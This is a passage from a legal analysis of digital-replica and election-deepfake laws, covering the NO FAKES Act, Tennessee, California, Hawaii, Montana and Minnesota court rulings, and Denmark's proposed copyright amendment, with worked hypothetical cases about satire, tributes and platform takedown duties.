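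If the 2025 terms became law, the actor would have a claim in every state. She would not have to prove that her voice had commercial value, and the fixed $25,000, plus legal fees if she won, might persuade a lawyer to take her case. The principal would gain a way to get her recording removed. The 2025 version would also be classified as intellectual property law under Section 230, which would settle the question that divided the appeals courts over Karen Hepp's photograph, at least for replicas.

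### An impressionist, a documentary and a tribute

The California and federal definitions don't cover a comedian who imitates a senator's voice on a podcast, because the imitation isn't computer-generated. Tennessee's definition of a voice includes simulations whether or not a computer made them, so the definition that helps actors whose voices are cloned also covers human impressionists. If the comedian performs a sketch mocking the senator, Tennessee's satire exemption should protect him. If he records a Christmas song in a living country star's voice, with no joke in it, he may be liable even though he used only his own voice. If he runs the senator sketch through software to sound more like the senator, he would need the federal bill's satire exception as well.

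A documentary filmmaker might clone a dead politician's voice to read letters the politician wrote. California exempts a documentary's portrayal of someone as himself unless the filmmaker intends to create, and does create, the false impression that the recording is authentic. A caption or an announcement in the opening titles should be enough to keep the exemption. The 2025 federal text withdrew the exemption if the replica created that impression, whatever the filmmaker intended, so a viewer who tuned in halfway through and missed the disclosure might matter more. Both texts would let the filmmaker proceed without asking the family.

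Suppose a fan writes a new song as a tribute to a singer who died fifteen years ago, generates it in the singer's voice, labels it clearly and posts it for free. The song is sincere, so the exceptions for satire and parody do not apply, and it is neither news nor biography. In California she owes the estate at least $10,000. In Tennessee her liability depends on whether the heirs have kept using the singer's identity commercially, because after the first ten years, a two-year gap in use ends the right. The 2025 federal text similarly made renewal depend on active public use. A human tribute singer could generally perform the same song on stage legally, at least outside Tennessee.

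The fan's case shows the weakness of these laws most clearly. She deceives nobody, and the singer is dead and cannot be hurt. The best argument against her is that the singer's family may find the synthetic voice painful to hear. But these laws give the right to whoever inherited or bought it, which may be a company. If a famous man's former manager had bought the right, the man's daughter could owe the manager money for posting a clone of her father reading her a bedtime story.

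### Who gets to license a face?

Jennifer Rothman, who thinks existing law already covers most commercial fakes, has criticized successive drafts of the NO FAKES Act because they would let other people control someone's replica. A record label, for example, could ask an eighteen-year-old singer to license her replica in her first contract. The 2025 version limited licenses to ten years and required a document, signed by her or an authorized representative, with a reasonably specific description of the uses. But a specific clause could still cover nearly everything she does for a living, such as "songs, advertisements and social media posts released by the label". The label could then release songs she never sang to fans who believe she did, and ask for another ten years when the license expired.

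Supporters can reply that a cap improves matters because labels already ask for such clauses and few states limit their length. That is true, but a federal statute on what makes a license valid would also help a label defend the clause before a judge who might otherwise have found it unfair. A right to approve each new use, or to withdraw after a year or two, would address Rothman's objection better than a time limit, though it would make replicas worth less to the companies paying for them.

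Rothman also fears that a federal law will displace stronger state ones. According to Piracy Monitor, the bill would pre-empt future state laws on digital replicas. The 2025 version kept state laws that existed on January 2, 2025, as well as later ones on sexual and election fakes. That cutoff would preserve the ELVIS Act and California's statutes, but not New York's amendment of December 2025. Film studios and platforms reasonably object that fifty sets of definitions are expensive to follow. Uniform exceptions would address most of that concern and still let states give performers more control over their licenses.

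### The removal rules

The NO FAKES Act would require platforms to remove material after a complaint, as the Take It Down Act does. Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, oppose the bill and warn of a "heckler's veto" over online content. NetChoice's Amy Bos called it a "dangerous financial incentive" to remove lawful posts. NetChoice has a stake in the matter because its members would pay the penalties, but the incentive is real, since those penalties could reach $750,000.

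Platforms also face a harder judgment than under the Take It Down Act. A moderator can see whether a picture shows a naked person. For a complaint about a voice, the moderator must decide whether a computer made it, whose voice it is, whether that person agreed, and whether the recording is satire. Copyright notices raise similar questions, and some hosts have responded to them by removing material they doubted was unlawful. The candidate in case D could complain about the parody video, and a cautious platform would probably delete it, although a court would have protected it.

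The 2025 version set a penalty of at least $25,000 for knowingly false complaints, a safeguard that the Take It Down Act lacks. The penalty would deter a liar but not the candidate, who may sincerely believe that the parody is illegal. The comedian would have had little recourse except going to court.

Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reported before the committee vote that platforms would have to monitor for replicas as well as remove them on request. The bill's 2025 version relied on digital fingerprints, which let software recognize further copies of a file. With fingerprints, the principal would not have to report each new copy of the fake recording of her. But they would also match a news report that plays the recording to explain that it is fake, and software cannot easily distinguish the two uses.

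Supporters' best defense of a removal duty is that without one, a replica right would be nearly useless against anonymous makers, as most of the principal's difficulties show. But the duty could be limited to replicas that a reasonable person would take for real, with human review of anything involving a public official. That would keep most of the benefit for the principal and endanger far less satire.

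### Denmark's proposal

Denmark's government wants to add a similar right to its Copyright Act. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill on October 8, 2026, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Parliament must still approve it, and Stampe hopes it will take effect around the turn of the year. An earlier draft was to take effect on July 1, 2026. The government had to notify the European Commission of that draft, and the Commission sent comments in February, according to IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026).

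The notified text, the *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, forbids making realistic digital imitations of a person's "personal physical characteristics" available to the public without consent. The person need not prove falsehood, commercial use or harm, and the protection lasts until 50 years after her death. A separate section protects performances. The draft extends the Copyright Act's compensation rule to imitated performers but offers ordinary people only removal of the imitation.

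Danish law already punishes defamation and the improper manipulation of someone's appearance, and its courts can order deletion after a conviction. The ministry mainly wanted to trigger the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to deal with notices of illegal content. According to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, a user who sends such a notice must give a precise and substantiated explanation of why the content is illegal. The principal could cite one short section and state that she never agreed, which is easier than explaining defamation law to a moderator.

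The draft exempts satire, parody, social criticism and similar work, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. The think tank Justitia objected that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation", according to a question to the minister in the records of the Danish parliament's culture committee (*Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*). The vagueness is more worrying because the draft's commentary lists reputation among those interests, and satire often aims to damage a politician's reputation. A lifelike sketch could therefore lose its protection if some viewers believed it and the politician's reputation suffered.

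Stampe concedes that the line will be hard to draw and wants the courts to draw it. She has said that someone turned a photograph from her profile into a video of her speaking, and that she found it intrusive even if it was labeled as satire. Her reaction is understandable, but others who feel the same way will report labeled satire, and platforms will handle most of those reports long before any court does.

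The Dutch copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz objects instead that copyright is the wrong framework. A committee question from October 2025 (Folketinget, 2025) summarizes the apparent paradox that copyright traditionally encourages the sharing of creative work through licenses and payment, whereas this law is supposed to stop sharing. Rothman's concern about singers who license their replicas is closely related. The draft partly avoids the problem for ordinary people by giving them only removal, which leaves less for anyone to buy.

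The duty to remove content would also apply only in Denmark. The Danish culture ministry acknowledged in its summary of the 2025 political agreement that content removed there could remain visible on the same platforms elsewhere. This would matter little to a Danish school principal, since the people whose opinion matters to her live nearby, but a Danish actor whose cloned voice is used to sell insurance in Germany would still need a German remedy.

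## Election deepfake laws and the vagueness rulings

By spring 2025, at least 22 American states had passed separate laws on deepfakes of candidates and elections, according to a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen that PYMNTS cites. Federal judges have since ruled against laws in California, Hawaii and Montana, while Minnesota's remains in force. The California ruling, *Kohls v. Bonta*, deals most directly with whether existing tort law is sufficient.

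### California's ban

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, a political satirist who posts as "Mr. Reagan", released a video in which an AI imitation of Vice President Kamala Harris says things she never said. He labeled it a parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without saying so.

That September, California enacted AB 2839, which banned "materially deceptive" media, meaning audio or images intentionally created or altered so that a reasonable person would mistake them for an authentic record. The ban covered fakes that showed a candidate or elected official doing or saying something he had not, if they were "reasonably likely" to harm his reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered fakes of election officials, ballots and voting machines, if they were reasonably likely to "falsely undermine confidence" in the result. Satirical fakes were lawful only with a prominent label.

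Kohls sued, and the satirical website The Babylon Bee and another online humorist, Kelly Chang Rickert, joined him. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California temporarily blocked the law in October 2024, then ruled against it permanently on August 29, 2025, in his *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

Mendez agreed that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections. The examples before him included robocalls, supposedly from President Biden, that urged New Hampshire voters not to vote in the 2024 primary. But he objected to how the legislature had written the law.

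### Punishing only harmful fakes

A viewpoint-based law not only restricts speech by its content but also favors one side of a subject. AB 2839 penalized only fakes that could hurt a candidate or reduce confidence in an election, so it allowed a fake of a candidate rescuing a child from a river but penalized one of him pushing a child in. Mendez called this the essence of viewpoint discrimination. Such a law is invalid as a whole, even if a neutral law could constitutionally cover much of the same speech.

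Defamation law also allows suits over damaging falsehoods but not flattering ones, and courts do not regard that as viewpoint discrimination. But a defamation plaintiff has to show that a false statement of fact injured her reputation. AB 2839 also counted harm to "electoral prospects", and the purpose of campaigning against an opponent is to harm his electoral prospects.

The law also treated speakers differently. A candidate could post a fake of himself if he labeled it, and broadcasters and websites were exempt from damages. An ordinary voter who posted a fake of the same candidate, clearly marked as AI, could still be liable unless it counted as satire.

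Mendez thought AB 2839's most significant departure from tort law was who could sue. Only the person defamed can bring a defamation claim, but AB 2839 let anyone who received a fake seek a court order, damages and legal fees, even from someone who had merely reposted it. A candidate's volunteers could have sued every comedian who mocked him with a fake, and even comedians who won would have had to defend every suit.

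Finally, AB 2839 required only that harm be "reasonably likely", so someone could break the law with a video that fooled nobody and changed no votes. Fraud, by contrast, requires that somebody relied on the lie and lost something by it, and defamation is similarly concerned with damage to a reputation.

Hawaii's Act 191 avoided some of these faults but had others. It covered digitally made fakes of people in material that supported or opposed a candidate or ballot measure. It applied from February of each election year until the general election. A person broke the law by distributing such a fake in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or "changing the voting behavior of voters". A first offense was usually a petty misdemeanor.

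That wording covers fakes that help a candidate as well as fakes that hurt one. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Shanlyn Park accepted that the Act was neutral on its face, but she thought its enforcement probably would not be, because candidates don't sue over fakes that win them votes. Neutrality also made the Act much broader, since nearly all campaign speech is meant to change how someone votes. The state's lawyer conceded that the Act could apply to a private message that only one person saw.

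Drafters who limit a law to harmful fakes invite the objection that defeated California's law, but covering all influential fakes would restrict far more speech.

### The vagueness holding

Vagueness is a separate fault from viewpoint discrimination and has a different constitutional source. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to punish people without due process of law, which includes fair notice of what is illegal. A vague law denies people that notice and lets enforcers apply it as they please. Judges don't demand perfect clarity, but they are stricter with laws that restrict speech, because people unsure of the limits tend to keep quiet.

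Mendez found AB 2839 vague because its main tests depended on value judgments. The central phrase was "reasonably likely to harm the reputation or electoral prospects of a candidate", and some of its words are less clear than others.

- **"Reasonably likely."** The satirist had to predict the effect of a video before posting it. The law did not specify how much harm counted, a gap that an earlier appeals court had criticized in a different law against practices "likely to harm".
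- **"Harm."** The effect depends on who is watching. Mendez imagined a satirical fake in which a candidate calls for open borders and an amnesty for undocumented immigrants. It might delight his base and alienate everyone else.
- **"Reputation."** Jurors apply this word in every defamation case, so it would be hard to call it vague by itself. But the law said "or", so a fake that left a reputation intact could still be illegal.
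- **"Electoral prospects."** Campaign professionals disagree about what wins votes. Mendez called predictions of this kind "nebulous and intangible at best".

The phrase about undermining confidence in an election has the same problem. Mendez feared that any official, or anyone who received a fake, would be free to decide what undermined confidence. The word "falsely" adds another problem. If a voting machine really broke down and someone illustrated the story with an invented picture, the picture would be false, but the doubts it raised might be justified.

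At the hearing, Mendez asked the state's lawyer whether the law covered the Harris video that prompted the lawsuit. The lawyer took no position, which Mendez treated as strong evidence of vagueness. The video was a typical example of what the law was about, so if the state's own lawyer could not classify it, a satirist could hardly be expected to. A single hard case usually proves less, because every law produces some and lawyers often avoid committing their clients.

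Park found the Hawaiian standard vague for similar reasons. Speakers had to judge for themselves the "risk" of changing votes, and prosecutors then had to judge it according to their own values and biases. She thought this could lead to enforcement that discriminated by viewpoint. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026), Clay Calvert describes her ruling as an important victory for satire.

Park also relied on the Act's undefined terms, such as "digital technology", which could cover even a minor alteration of an image. But neither judge singled out as vague the test of whether a reasonable person would believe a recording was authentic. Juries can apply that test, and defamation law already requires a similar one. A legislature could therefore keep it, define the technology covered, and replace the prediction of political harm with something easier to prove, such as the maker's intent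 to deceive voters about a specific fact.

### Do torts already give candidates recourse?

Both laws had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a state to use the least restrictive means available. Mendez held that California had not done so, partly because "privacy torts, copyright infringement, or defamation already provide recourse" to people whose reputations suffer from altered depictions.

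This is true of some candidates, but it does not address the interest that Mendez had just called compelling, the integrity of the election. Voters have no tort claim when a fake changes their vote. Suppose a realistic fake recording of a candidate announcing his withdrawal appears on the Saturday before polling day. He would have a poor defamation claim, because withdrawing is not disgraceful. If the recording had him accepting a bribe, he would have a good claim, but he would still have to identify the maker and prove actual malice. The verdict would come long after the winner had taken office, and damages would not change the result. A fake of a ballot box may not depict anyone who could sue.

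Park reached the same result more cautiously. She held that Hawaii had to show that existing torts were insufficient and had offered no evidence of this, but she did not find that they were sufficient. The state had conceded that much of what the Act restricted would be defamatory anyway. Another state might do better if its legislature first collected evidence of how candidates' lawsuits over fakes had gone.

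AB 2839 made suits easier to win, but it probably would not have made them much faster. A candidate suing under it would still have had to find an anonymous maker, and a judge asked on Saturday to delete the recording would still have faced the rule against prior restraints.

Candidates can also rebut fakes far more effectively than most victims, such as a school principal with no press office. If a fake shows a candidate withdrawing, he can say on camera within the hour that he is still running, and reporters have every reason to cover it. This works less well against a convincing fake of a private conversation, because he can only deny it, as a guilty politician might also do.

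The experts disagreed about how well counter-speech works. California's expert argued that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast to correct. The challengers' expert cited Community Notes, X's system for users to add corrections to posts, as evidence that fact-checking can work at scale. In Hawaii, experts for both sides agreed that teaching people to recognize deepfakes would help, and the state's expert objected mainly that it would cost more than a ban. Park replied that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency. That is sound constitutional law, but media literacy lessons take years and would do little about a recording released the night before a vote.

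Narrower election laws are a better alternative than torts or education. Mendez suggested prohibiting lies about the time, place or manner of voting, or false speech that interferes with voters. Hawaii already makes it an offense to knowingly publish false information about voting procedures or a candidate's withdrawal. That law would cover the fake withdrawal whether the forger used AI or an impressionist, and nobody would have to guess its effect on the vote.

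A law against false statements about voting procedure might not cover the New Hampshire robocalls, since urging people to stay home is bad advice rather than a false claim about how to vote. The lie was about who was calling. A law against impersonating a candidate to stop people from voting could cover the calls without affecting parody.

Mendez therefore overstated what tort law can do, but AB 2839 would probably have been struck down even without that argument. The availability of narrower statutes was enough for the law to fail strict scrutiny, and the vagueness holding did not depend on tort law.

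### The separate law for platforms

A companion California law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported close to an election. The deadline was 72 hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. X and the video site Rumble challenged the law.

Mendez ruled for the plaintiffs at a hearing on August 5, 2025, because Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws. His written judgment, *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), expressly leaves the free-speech claims undecided, so the ruling does not show whether a removal duty for election fakes would violate the First Amendment. Congress could create such a duty, as it did for intimate images, but moderators would have to decide within three days whether a clip of a politician was satire.

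### Pride flags in Montana

The plaintiffs in the Montana case are Dan Bartel, a former Republican state legislator rather than a professional satirist, and the political committee he runs, Accountability in State Government. In early 2026 the committee mailed voters AI-altered pictures of legislators holding pride flags and wearing pronoun badges, to criticize their voting records. Another mailer showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a gas pump, a reference to a gas tax bill, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026). The institute represents Bartel and was also involved in the California challenge.

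Montana's 2025 law forbids distributing an election communication within 60 days of voting if the sender "knew or should have known" that it was a deepfake. It covers synthetic media made with intent to injure a candidate's reputation or deceive a voter, and exempts satire and parody. Three candidates complained, including Jennifer Carlson, a Republican shown with a flag in one mailer. In April, Chris Gallus, the state's commissioner of political practices, wrote to the committee that he was investigating and set a deadline for its reply.

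On August 20, Gallus dismissed the complaints because the mailers were "humorous or outlandish" enough to be satire, as Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*. The next morning, Judge Susan Watters held a hearing on Bartel's request to block the law. She decided that the dismissals had not ended the dispute and granted a preliminary injunction on September 16.

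According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, Judge Watters found that Montana's AI campaign ad law has a compelling purpose but restricts speech by content and viewpoint and is too broad for that purpose. Bartel also argued that the law was vague, but Watters based her ruling on free speech. The order protects only Bartel and his committee, because in *Trump v. CASA* the U.S. Supreme Court limited federal judges' power to block a law for everyone. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, reports that the order lets the committee run the advertisements it had planned for the general election.

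Tort law might offer little to a candidate in Carlson's position. Most people do not think it shameful to hold a pride flag, so a defamation claim would depend on finding a substantial and respectable minority who did. False light fits better, since she never held the flag, but the committee would say it was making a point about her votes. She may have no remedy at all, which seems acceptable because she can tell voters the photograph is fake and explain her record, and the alternative is to let an official decide whether a campaign picture is funny enough to be legal.

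Gallus reached a reasonable decision, but it came nearly four months after his letter. A satire exemption protects a speaker much less if he learns only after an investigation that it applies to him.

### Minnesota: standing and delay

Minnesota's election deepfake law makes it a crime to distribute a realistic fake of someone without that person's consent before an election or nominating convention, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. As enacted in 2023, it applied to anyone who knew or "reasonably should know" that the item was a deepfake, a lower standard than the actual malice a candidate must prove in a defamation suit. A state or local candidate who breaks the law forfeits the nomination or office.

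Kohls challenged this law too, along with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had shared Musk's post of the Harris video. The Eighth Circuit ruled against both on February 9, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* quotes the decision at length.

Kohls lacked standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs to sue. The law covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe, and he labels his videos as parodies, so he had no reason to fear it. He also argued that other people would be afraid to share his work, but the judges wanted evidence of that and noted that people had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times.

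Franson did have standing, because she had shared the video without a label. She lost because she waited 16 months to ask for a preliminary injunction against a law she had voted for. The judges declined to give guidance on whether the law is constitutional. Both plaintiffs can continue their case in the trial court, where Franson's delay will matter less to her request for a permanent injunction.

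X also sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison. On December 2, 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino held that X had no standing to argue that Section 230 overrides the law. X had not shown that it ever distributes deepfakes with the intent to influence an election, and its lawyer admitted as much, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. FindLaw reports that X's Fourteenth Amendment claim was dismissed but the case continues. X has since rewritten its complaint, and in the latest reported step Ellison asked the judge to dismiss the new version, again for lack of standing (Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*).

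### The candidate's case

In case D, a comedian makes a parody video that shows a candidate saying things he never said. The candidate's defamation claim is weak because reasonable viewers would recognize the video as a joke. Depending on the state, an election deepfake law may give him another remedy.

Under AB 2839, a plaintiff could have argued that the video itself looked authentic, regardless of how viewers took the jokes. California had conceded that a voter might think the Harris video was real. The comedian could have avoided liability by adding the required label, but Judge Mendez found that its text would often have filled the screen, and wrote that a compulsory label "would kill the joke". Judge Park agreed about Hawaii's label, which had to stay on screen for the whole video in letters as large as any other text.

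On the Eighth Circuit's reading of Minnesota's law, the comedian is safe if she labels the video prominently. A fan who reposts the clip without its title, hoping the candidate will lose, is less safe and is in roughly Franson's position. If the comedian does not label the video, her liability depends on whether a reasonable person would believe it. She almost certainly meant to influence the election, so the intent requirement would not protect her.

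Montana's satire exemption should protect a satirist who makes a deepfake of a candidate, but the candidate can still file a complaint that she will have to answer, perhaps in the last weeks of the campaign. He may not mind if the complaint fails, as long as the investigation keeps her busy until the vote.

A candidate depicted in a comedian's deepfake has good reason to pursue a rival who cuts off the title and releases the clip as leaked footage. He can sue the rival for defamation if the invented words are discreditable, but the case would move too slowly to help him before the vote. If the words are merely unpopular, such as a promise to close the local hospital, he may have no good tort claim. A law against knowingly presenting a fake as a genuine recording in order to deceive voters would fill that gap without affecting the comedian. It would still face strict scrutiny, and a judge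 might well prefer that the candidate simply deny having said the words.

### Which laws remain in force

| Law | Result so far | Whom the ruling protects |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Permanently blocked as unconstitutional | Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert |
| California AB 2655 | Permanently blocked under Section 230 | X and Rumble |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Permanently blocked as unconstitutional | Everyone, against enforcement by the state |
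| Montana's 2025 law | Provisionally blocked on free-speech grounds | Bartel and his committee |
| Minnesota's 2023 law | No ruling on whether it is constitutional | Nobody |

No judge in these cases has upheld an election deepfake law on its merits, though Fortune (2026) describes the results as mixed. Minnesota's law has survived because the plaintiffs lacked standing or sued too late.

The California and Montana laws remain in effect for people outside those lawsuits. An official in either state would be unwise to enforce them against a comedian, who could cite the existing rulings. But those rulings do not bind other judges, so the comedian would have to hire a lawyer to find out whether the next judge agreed. Hawaii's Act also lets candidates and voter groups sue. Park's order binds only the officials, so it would not stop those suits, although her reasoning would be a strong defense.

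All these merits decisions come from trial courts in Ninth Circuit states, so a single appeal there could confirm or undo them. Minnesota is in the Eighth Circuit, and most of the other states in Public Citizen's count are in neither circuit.
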